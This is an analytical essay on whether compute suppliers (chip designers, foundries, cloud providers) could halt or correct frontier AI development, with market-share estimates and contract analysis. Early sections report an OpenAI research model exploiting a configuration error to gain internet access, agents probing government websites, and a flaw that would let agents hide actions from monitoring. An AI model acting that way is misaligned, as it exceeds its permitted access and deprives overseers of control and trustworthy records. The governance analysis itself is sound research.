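# Cloud providers and chip suppliers as points of correction for frontier AI

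## Why look at suppliers when asking who could correct AI risk?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Five prominent ones in late 2026 are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All of them need very large amounts of computing power, or compute, which they get by buying specialised chips, designing their own, or renting time on chips that a cloud company owns. The chips come out of a long supply chain, and at some steps only one or two companies can do the work. Suppliers might therefore be able to slow or stop dangerous AI development. If a handful of companies supply every developer, it might be easier to persuade or compel that handful than each developer in turn.

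The case for looking at suppliers starts from the idea of correction. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) defines this narrowly as people noticing that an AI system has begun to gain power in ways nobody intended, and stopping it. Some cases are easy, such as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It would be far harder to stop a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Carlsmith thinks correction could well succeed. Even if such systems had already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, he gave a 40 per cent chance that the problem would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, though he asked readers to hold that number lightly.

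He also describes a slower kind of correction, in which a bad incident leads to product recalls, new laws, changed safety standards or international agreements. High-profile nuclear accidents had a similar effect on nuclear power in the United States. Correction in this wider sense means noticing a dangerous flaw or practice in AI development and changing it, for example by pausing training, restricting a release or adding safeguards. A correction point is an organisation whose decision, alone or with those of a few others, can cause such a change.

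Noticing a problem does not guarantee that everyone responds to it. Carlsmith uses climate change as an analogy. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s, yet the problem has kept growing, partly because so many actors contribute to it. He expects AI developers to differ in how much risk they see and how much they will accept. Careful developers then come under pressure from careless ones, because they fall behind if they wait.

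The risk of at least one disastrous failure can grow with the number of developers. If each of five developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of such a failure, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With ten developers it is about 65 per cent. But the chances may not be independent. Carlsmith notes that the safety of different developers' systems can be correlated even if the developers do not coordinate, for instance because it depends on how easy such systems are to make safe. If the developers all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10 per cent however many there are.

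Carlsmith claims only that more actors mean more risk. The claim that one careless developer is enough for disaster is stronger, since it requires a failure that nobody else can contain, even with help from well-behaved AI systems. If the stronger claim is true, correction has to reach every developer, and a supplier that serves them all becomes a very attractive point of correction. If only the weaker claim is true, correcting most developers still helps a good deal, and there is less need to go through suppliers.

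### What a developer can do by itself

OpenAI corrected itself in September 2026. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS). Inference means running a model after training, and tool use means letting it operate software such as a browser. The wider pause came within hours of a separate disclosure on 25 September about OpenAI agents that had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Associated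 Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026).

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own confinement. It fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* uses the company's count of 11 days, which starts around 20 September. Counted from the wider halt, the pause lasted about six days.

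This was a real and fast correction, but OpenAI alone decided how long to stop and when its repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, said in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several further vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

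The September pause also didn't bind any other developer. OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer, when it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. PYMNTS titled its report on that slowdown *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, which shows the difficulty of one developer slowing down alone. Extending the September pause to all five developers would have taken four more decisions like OpenAI's, or one from a government, and President Trump was telling reporters that the United States would not be ["putting on brakes"]. Suppliers are the other group that might be able to correct the risk.

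### From the lithography machine to the developer

The chain begins with a lithography machine, which uses light to print a chip's circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. ASML's customers are mainly chip manufacturers, including foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, which chip designers pay to turn blank wafers into processors.

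To be usable, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that can deliver data to its processor quickly enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking memory chips. Packaging then joins the processor and its memory stacks on a common base so that they work as a single component. TSMC also sells packaging.

Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD own no leading-edge factories. They design the circuits, order production from the foundry and sell the finished accelerators (chips built for AI calculations). Google and Amazon also design accelerators, largely for their own data centres.

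Cloud companies install thousands of accelerators in buildings with enough power, cooling and networking to run them as one machine, and rent out time on them. The largest data centre owners, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. At the end of the chain, developers use the chips to train models and then to run them for paying customers. One company can hold several of these positions. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and develops frontier models.

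The effect of a company's refusal depends on its place in this chain. Developers can replace one cloud provider with another, so a refusal by one achieves little unless the other refuses too. But a cloud provider cannot do a foundry's work, so if every company at any one layer refused, no new compute would reach developers. It makes sense to start with the layer that has the fewest companies, because fewer would have to refuse there.

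That reasoning covers only new compute, not the chips already installed. A developer with a million chips might expect another million over the coming year. If the foundry stops deliveries, the developer ends the year with half the compute it had planned on, but it can still do everything it does today. The effect is even less direct if ASML stops selling machines, because the foundry can keep making chips with the machines it has, provided someone maintains them, and loses only the ability to expand. A cloud provider that cuts off a tenant immediately removes some of the installed compute the tenant relies on. If the developer owns its chips outright, no supplier can simply switch them off. OpenAI's pause in September took effect immediately because it acted on installed compute.

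### Why compute looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for working through compute. Its nineteen authors included OpenAI staff and academics. The paper begins with the importance of compute. The amount used to train notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years, and developers kept paying for more because it reliably produced better models. The paper then names four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI.

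Large-scale AI training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in big buildings that draw a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, once considered large, would use more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Some sites might escape notice underground or inside other industrial facilities, and finding a data centre does not reveal which models its chips are training.

Computing hardware is excludable, meaning that an owner can keep others from using it. Whoever possesses a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, and only one user can occupy it at a time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

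Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for a research team's talent. Finally, compute comes from a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues point to the dominance of TSMC and ASML and to the small number of chip designers and large cloud providers. They add that supply is inelastic because newcomers face high barriers. EUV machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

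The paper rates compute against the other inputs to AI and the resulting trained model. These ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
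| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Only the last column, concentration, concerns the number of suppliers. Steel mills are easy to find, a mill can refuse a customer, and anyone can weigh the product, but so many companies make steel that a refusal by one of them would hardly matter. If a hundred companies made AI chips, compute would still be detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and a government could still regulate it with more inspectors. But we could no longer hope for a few suppliers to correct many developers. According to the paper, concentration also strengthens the other three properties, presumably because a few sellers are easier to keep track of than many.

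Trained models also score high on concentration (bottom right-hand cell), because few organisations can make them. A 2024 count put the number of organisations at the frontier of AI development in the tens, compared with fewer than three suppliers at several critical steps of the chip supply chain. If the frontier is really five companies, the advantage of going through suppliers because there are fewer of them is much smaller.

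Compute also gives suppliers little control over a model once copies have spread. Running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, so a supplier that withheld compute could hinder the next large training run, or a service with millions of users, but a stolen copy could still run on a small cluster. Sastry and colleagues also warn that controls on compute can concentrate power with whoever operates them, and that they give developers a reason to seek other sources.

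### When a supplier is a correction point

Even when there are few suppliers, a supplier can correct AI development only if developers cannot replace it, it can tell what should be stopped, and it is willing or obliged to act.

A developer can replace a supplier by finding another seller, designing its own chip, or making do with the chips it already has. To avoid the correction, it has to manage without the supplier for as long as the correction needs to last, which could be anything from a six-day pause to a ten-year halt.

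Companies far up the chain have more difficulty telling what should be stopped. ASML can know which factories have its machines without knowing anything about a particular training run. A cloud provider is closer to the activity, but even it might not have spotted the error in OpenAI's research environment. The need to recognize danger may therefore conflict with the need to be irreplaceable, since the companies with the fewest substitutes tend to be the furthest from the model. However, a supplier could act on a warning from a regulator, an outside evaluator or the developer itself, if the warning arrives in time and the supplier has grounds to believe it.

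None of the four properties of compute bears on whether a supplier would act. A supplier that refuses a frontier developer loses a very large customer, and if it acts alone, the developer may simply buy from a rival. A contract or a law could require a supplier to refuse, as US export controls already do for some sales of advanced chips. When a law requires the refusal, the government makes the decision and the supplier carries it out.

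## How few companies are there at each layer of the supply chain?

Most of what outsiders know about who holds AI chips comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. It publishes linked estimates of how many chips each designer has sold, which companies own them and, since September 2026, which developers use them. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers ownership and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers use, both as of the end of 2025. For memory, packaging, foundries and lithography, *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* collects market shares from company statements, analysts and the press. It was published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and its figures are older and rougher than Epoch AI's.

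The first three rows of the table measure compute in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed.

| Layer | What the share is a share of | Date | Largest companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Compute used by five US developers, 6.1 million H100-equivalents | December 2025 | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16%, SpaceXAI 10% |
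| Chip owners | Cumulative sales of AI compute, about 20 million H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | Google 25%, Meta about 12%; 71% for these two plus Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle |
| Chip designers | The same 20 million | End of 2025 | Nvidia about 65%, Google about 19% |
| High-bandwidth memory | HBM market | Reported in 2025 | SK Hynix over 50%; Samsung and Micron most of the rest |
| Advanced packaging | No reliable public share | 2025 | TSMC, Samsung and Intel |
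| Leading-edge foundry | Contracts for the most advanced chips | 2024 | TSMC 90% |
| Foundry, accelerators only | The world's AI accelerators | 2024 | TSMC 99%, by its own account |
| EUV lithography | Commercial EUV machines | 2025 | ASML 100% |

The 20 million figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The designers' shares are calculated from that total. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents, and Google's own chips, called TPUs, came to about 3.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The OECD gives Nvidia a higher share, over 80 per cent, but it counts only GPUs, which excludes TPUs.

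Not all of the 20 million were running, because chips take weeks or months to install. Assuming a delay of one quarter, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were operating at the end of 2025 and that the five developers used about 38 per cent of them. If the delay was two quarters, the operating total falls to about 12 million and the developers' share rises to about half. Either way, much of the world's AI compute was used for other things, such as choosing advertisements, generating video or running smaller developers' models.

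Ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, though its newsletter gives about two-thirds, so these figures are approximate. The rise may not last. Nvidia told investors that its growth in the quarter ending January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers.

There is little public information on chip packaging. The OECD reports that the chip manufacturers TSMC, Samsung and Intel have been building their own capacity to package advanced chips and want to outsource less of the work to specialists such as ASE and Amkor.

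### How Epoch builds its estimates

Chip companies rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch estimates sales from revenue. For Nvidia, it takes each quarter's revenue from AI hardware, uses remarks on earnings calls to split it among chip models, and divides each part by an estimated price. For instance, if $25 billion of revenue came from H100s at $25,000 each, Nvidia sold a million. The price estimates are a weak point, since reported H100 prices in 2023 and 2024 ranged from about $20,000 to $40,000.

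Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is slightly too high for Hopper and about 15 per cent too low for Blackwell. That seems quite good for an outside estimate.

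Google had no TPU sales to report for those years because it kept the chips and rented out time on them. Epoch AI instead estimates how much Google paid Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, and divides that by a chip price estimated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium chips, Epoch AI relies mainly on a single disclosure from Amazon, and it is least confident in this estimate. For most of the intervals in its sales data, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

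To count different chips together, Epoch compares their peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion of these operations per second and Amazon's Trainium2 can do 1,299 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 of an H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. These speeds are theoretical, and a chip's memory or software can make it more or less useful than its rating.

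Assigning chips to owners takes more guesswork. Nvidia has said several times that its few largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue or slightly more. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending to divide that revenue among them. For 2025, it estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta for 13, Amazon and Google for 9 each, and Oracle for 7 to 8.

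A large customer's share of revenue slightly understates its share of chips, because large customers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5 and 10 per cent, they get 3 to 6 per cent more chips than an estimate based on the average price would give.

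Epoch AI also uses "ownership" loosely. Outside investors hold part of Colossus 2, one of SpaceX's data centres near Memphis, but for simplicity it credits the whole site to SpaceX's AI subsidiary. This hardly affects the totals, but it could matter for correction because a lender or co-owner may have some say over what happens to the chips.

The estimates of use rest on different evidence for each developer. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents using the mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million. The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo in which OpenAI, its competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. The size of Anthropic's largest known sites is at least consistent with that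 figure.

Epoch estimates Google DeepMind's compute as a share of Google's. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69 per cent were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35 per cent of the cloud half (much of it businesses using Google's Gemini models) and 57 per cent of the other half, or 46 per cent overall. Multiplying 4.98 million by 0.69 and 0.46 gives about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The two DeepMind percentages are largely guesses (Epoch calls its corresponding guess for Meta "vibe-sy"), so the interval is very wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

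SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval, because SpaceX described its data centres in stock market filings. Even so, Epoch gives two different medians for it, 615,000 in its launch post and 635,000 in its documentation.

Some of these errors would affect several companies at once. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has also overestimated how many Nvidia chips each owner has, but the owners' shares hardly change. Epoch AI therefore warns that two owners' ranges can overlap even when there is little doubt about which owner has more.

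### The effective number of companies

Counting names treats a giant and a minnow alike. The effective number corrects for this. You square each company's share, add up the squares, and divide one by the sum. Five equal companies give 1 ÷ (5 × 0.2²), which is 5. If one of the five had 80 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, the squares would add up to 0.65 and the effective number would be about 1.5. (The sum of squares is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use when they judge mergers.)

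For the five developers, using the medians and 90 per cent intervals from Epoch AI's launch post, the calculation looks like this:

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 0.284 | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 0.258 | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 0.194 | 0.038 |
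| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 0.163 | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 1 | 0.222 |

One divided by 0.222 is 4.5. The calculation counts only the compute of these five developers, so the result cannot exceed 5. Setting each developer's compute to the point in its interval that makes the group most unequal lowers the result to about 3.6, and making the developers as equal as the intervals allow raises it to about 4.9. Either extreme would require Epoch to be badly wrong about several developers, with each error in the direction that produces that extreme.

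The effective number has a drawback as a measure for safety, because squaring the shares gives small developers little weight. If five smaller developers with 200,000 H100-equivalents each joined the list, there would be ten companies to correct, but the effective number would rise only to about 6. The plain count of developers is the better guide if one careless developer is enough for a disaster.

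The same calculation for owners needs a share for each hyperscaler. Google has 25 per cent of the 20 million and Meta about 12, which leaves 34 for the other three. Based on their purchases from Nvidia, plus Amazon's own chips, Microsoft has roughly 17, Amazon 11 and Oracle 6. If the total includes only what these five own, the effective number of owners is about 4.1. Splitting the 34 per cent evenly would raise it only to 4.4, so errors in the rough split would probably have little effect on the result.

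Owners outside the top five held the other 29 per cent of compute. CoreWeave, probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips, had about 852,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 per cent of the total. SpaceX's AI subsidiary had about 3 per cent, and Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips. The rest belonged to dozens of neoclouds, companies like Tesla, and projects that national governments had promoted. If all the owners outside the top five were tiny, the effective number of owners for the whole 20 million H100-equivalents would be about 8.2. If they were all as big as CoreWeave, it would be about 7.5. Including them therefore roughly doubles the effective number, from 4 to about 8.

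I think the larger figure is the fairer comparison with the developers' 4.5, because a developer cut off by its provider can look for chips anywhere, including at a neocloud. Even the smaller figure is only slightly below 4.5. Three of the owners, Google, Meta and SpaceX, also contain frontier developers, so asking Google to refuse compute to Google DeepMind, for example, means asking Google to correct itself.

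There are far fewer chip designers. Nvidia accounts for 65 per cent of cumulative compute and Google for 19 per cent, while Amazon, AMD, Huawei and a few others share the remaining 16 per cent. However that remainder is divided, the effective number of designers (one divided by the sum of the squared shares) is between 2.1 and 2.2. Using either end of Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs widens the range only slightly, to between 2.0 and 2.3. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, but there are few of these compared with Google's and Amazon's.

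High-bandwidth memory is about as concentrated as chip design, or slightly less. If SK Hynix has half of the market and Samsung and Micron have a quarter each, the effective number of companies is about 2.7. That number is lower if SK Hynix has more than half, or if Samsung and Micron have very unequal shares.

TSMC makes 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, which gives an effective number of about 1.2 companies at the foundry layer. TSMC's management said in 2024 that it made 99 per cent of AI accelerators, which would give 1.02, but this may overstate its share. The OECD reports that Intel has begun large-scale production of its most advanced chips in the United States, which could eventually lower TSMC's share. The effective number for EUV machines is exactly 1, because neither Nikon nor Canon, the other two large lithography companies, has made the technology work commercially.

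The number of companies first falls at chip design, not at the cloud layer. It drops to about two there, and to one at the foundry and the lithography machine. At least one other layer also has few companies. It supplies the specialised software that designers use to lay out and test chips, and the ready-made circuit designs they build them from. According to the OECD, three companies (Cadence, Synopsys and Arm) account for over 60 per cent of the software market and 70 per cent of the market for circuit designs.

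All the compute figures here are nine months old, and the industry changes quickly. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, of which about 1.1 million were available to SpaceXAI, compared with roughly 0.6 million in December. Anthropic used to rent nearly all its compute, but it has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom, and Epoch AI estimates that it may end up owning 10 to 20 per cent of the TPUs made in 2026. That would add another developer to the list of compute owners.

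### Why a large share is not yet power over a developer

Meta owned about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 but had no cloud business, so nobody outside the company depended on its chips and Meta could not have corrected another developer by withholding them. Google owned a quarter of the world's compute, but only part of it served outside customers. About 3.4 million of its H100-equivalents were running, half of them for Google Cloud, and DeepMind's models used perhaps a third of that half. By Epoch AI's median estimates, this left about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for outside customers, or 7 per cent of the compute operating worldwide.

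A provider with a small share of the world market can still have a lot of power over a developer that keeps an important part of its work there. CoreWeave had only 4 per cent of the world's compute, but it is one of OpenAI's three main suppliers. Market share is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a provider could do to such a developer by refusing service.

A supplier with 20 per cent of the market can do more damage by cutting off a developer when its competitors are fully booked than when they have idle machines. Supply was tight in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour of GPU time had risen by about 30 per cent that year, which suggests that few machines were idle. But a rich developer doesn't need idle machines if it can outbid the customers who are using them. There was plenty to bid for, since more than half of the compute operating at the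 end of 2025 was probably being used by someone other than the five developers.

Software can tie a developer to a supplier more closely than market share suggests. Nvidia's CUDA, the programming environment for running AI work on its chips, is close to an industry standard. A developer whose code depends on CUDA can't switch quickly to another designer's chips, even if they are available. Google DeepMind can run its models on TPUs, so Nvidia's 65 per cent share matters much less to it.

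Companies that compete at one layer may share a supplier further up the chain. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium changes chip designer, but if the 99 per cent figure for TSMC is even roughly right, TSMC still makes the chips.

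## Which suppliers do the frontier developers depend on, and how many would have to refuse?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratories and SpaceXAI belong to companies that own a great deal of hardware, though Google and Meta also rent some. The table shows which suppliers each developer uses, based on Epoch AI's account of who rents from whom and on contracts that became public in 2025 and 2026.

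| Developer | Compute its own company owns | Main outside suppliers | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very little | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon | Nvidia |
| Anthropic | Very little | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Broadcom, Nscale, Lambda | Amazon Trainium, Google TPU, Nvidia; AMD from 2027 |
| Google DeepMind | Most of what it uses | SpaceX (rents chips to Google) | Google TPU, some Nvidia |
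| Meta | Most of what it uses | Google, CoreWeave | Nvidia |
| SpaceXAI | Most of what it uses | None of any size | Nvidia |

Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider until January 2025, when it gave up exclusivity but kept a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right that October. The next month, OpenAI and Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract for compute. Oracle's role includes Stargate, a $500 billion building plan. OpenAI, Oracle and the investors SoftBank and MGX expect to share its cost, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report carried by CNA.

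OpenAI would probably find Microsoft much the hardest of its four main suppliers to lose. According to the newsletter writer capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. Cost of revenue is roughly what a company spends on serving its customers, so the figure leaves out most training. The other suppliers' shares may also have grown since then.

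Google and SpaceX each have a frontier developer in-house and also supply its competitors. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre it had built for its own AI work, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month* (Moon, 2026) reports that SpaceX made a similar deal with Google days later, worth about $30 billion. Google will rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029, according to HotNews.ro's *Google va plăti către SpaceX 920 de milioane de dolari pe lună*. Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute but still ran short, and a representative attributed the deal to unexpectedly high demand for its AI products.

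SpaceX could therefore withdraw compute from two competing developers, and Google could withdraw it from Anthropic and Meta. SpaceX is less likely to cut off its own subsidiary. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has suggested that the company will keep its newer site, Colossus 2, for its own models.

### What Anthropic has signed

We know much more about Anthropic's contracts than about anyone else's, because Anthropic had to file a registration statement (an S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It filed the first public version on 26 October and amended it at least twice. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) collects the contracts described in the October version.

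| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, on lease | About $161.2bn | Five-year leases, some already running | Default only |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least $114.5bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon |
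| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | Serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | Serious breach, or missed delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Serious breach or missed delivery; for most of it, also if Lambda cannot secure a site in time |
| AMD | AMD | Probably over $20bn | From 2027 | Serious breach by AMD |

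Anthropic also expects to take another $125 billion to $150 billion worth of TPUs between 2028 and 2031, from Google and other providers.

Some of these amounts changed quickly. In the confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic owed Google $111.1 billion and Microsoft $31.4 billion, and the SpaceX contract was worth up to $84.5 billion. By 2 November, Anthropic owed Google $121.3 billion.

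The press has published at least seven totals for Anthropic's commitments. They cover largely the same contracts at different dates, so adding any of them together would be a mistake.

- $417 billion covers agreements with compute providers that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years. It comes from a Fortune report that UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* summarises. UA.News dates the agreements to the end of 2025, which looks wrong, because the big Google and Amazon contracts only begin in spring 2026 and Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments at the end of 2025 were about $55 billion.
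- About $450 billion covers cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years. The newsletter thezvi quotes this figure from The Wall Street Journal, which saw a draft. The deals that the Journal listed by name, with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda, add up to about $338 billion. As a count of cloud agreements, it presumably leaves out Broadcom's equipment leases.
- $518 billion is Reuters' figure from the September draft. It is the sum of the amounts for six partners: Broadcom, Google, Amazon, SpaceX, Microsoft and AMD. Nscale and Lambda are missing.
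- "More than $750 billion" includes contracts that Anthropic was still negotiating, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026).
- $782 billion to $807 billion is the sum that Tom's Hardware got by adding every deal named in the October filing, including the future TPUs. Anthropic had blanked out its own total in that version, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains.
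- $895.4 billion is Anthropic's own total from the amendment of 2 November, and runs to 2045. It includes contracts that Anthropic has not described. It leaves out the future TPUs and the AMD deal, which have no fixed dollar amounts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.
- $900.9 billion is the same measure eight days later, from the amendment of 10 November, as reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

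UA.News also mentions a five-year lease worth $125.2 billion before interest. This is probably part of Broadcom's $161.2 billion, which also consists of five-year leases.

Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion is the best guide to the size of its commitments. About $213.8 billion of that is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, finished buildings or regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Anthropic has to pay the rest, about three-quarters, more or less whatever happens.

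The total also suggests that the list of suppliers is incomplete. In the November figures, the seven largest suppliers in the table account for about $644 billion, so roughly $250 billion seems to belong to other contracts. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* describes dozens of deals, some with data-centre startups and former cryptocurrency miners.

The supplier's right to leave matters for correction, but most of the exit terms concern Anthropic's right to leave. In three cases the terms cover both sides. Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom can cancel the equipment leases unless the other defaults. Either Anthropic or Lambda can end $34.9 billion of their contract, but only if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its site in time. With SpaceX, either side can cancel for any reason on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so SpaceX could then lawfully stop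 supplying Anthropic.

### Suppliers in parallel and in series

Two suppliers are in parallel when the customer needs only one of them, and in series when the customer needs both. A house with a well and a mains connection has two parallel sources of water. If both pipes run through the same pump, the pump is in series with each source, and the house has no water when the pump breaks.

AI compute involves both arrangements. Here are three of the routes by which new chips reach Anthropic, leaving out memory and packaging:

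1. Amazon's cloud, with Trainium chips that Amazon designs, TSMC makes and ASML's machines print.
2. Google's cloud, with TPUs that Google and Broadcom design, TSMC makes and ASML's machines print.
3. Microsoft's cloud, with chips that Nvidia designs, TSMC makes and ASML's machines print.

Anthropic can get compute through any of the three routes, but each route needs every company on it. A blocking set is the smallest group of companies that includes at least one from every route (a minimum hitting set, in mathematics). Counting only cloud providers, the blocking set has three members, and the same is true counting only chip designers. But TSMC and ASML are each on all three routes, so either one is a blocking set by itself.

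Suppose Anthropic adds a fourth route, through Lambda's data centres with Nvidia chips. Four cloud providers would then have to refuse in order to block Anthropic, but still only three chip designers, because the third route already uses Nvidia chips. A developer can therefore sign many contracts without becoming less dependent on the companies further up the supply chain.

The capacities of suppliers in the same layer add up, and the layer with the smallest total limits the whole chain. If data centres could install 100,000 new chips a month, designers could together supply 80,000, and the foundry could make 60,000, developers would get 60,000. If a designer responsible for 15,000 refused to sell, the others could still supply 65,000, and developers would still get 60,000 once those designers had taken over its share of the foundry's output. If the foundry cut its output by 15,000, developers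 would get only 45,000.

A blocking set says nothing about speed, which still depends on whether a supplier controls installed chips or only new ones.

### Counting the cloud providers

At the end of 2025, OpenAI would have been cut off only if four companies had all stopped supplying it: Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. For Anthropic, it would have taken two, Amazon and Google. Cutting off both developers would have taken five companies, since Amazon supplied both.

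The other three developers mostly supply themselves. SpaceX would have to switch off SpaceXAI, and Google would have to switch off Google DeepMind. Cutting off Meta completely would require Google, CoreWeave and Meta itself to refuse. If we count these companies as suppliers, the blocking set for all five developers at the end of 2025 was seven companies: Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

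If we instead count only outside suppliers, no blocking set exists for those three at the cloud layer, because no outsider can switch off a data centre that a developer's parent owns and runs. Google also rents from SpaceX, but without that rental it would still have its own very large fleet of data centres.

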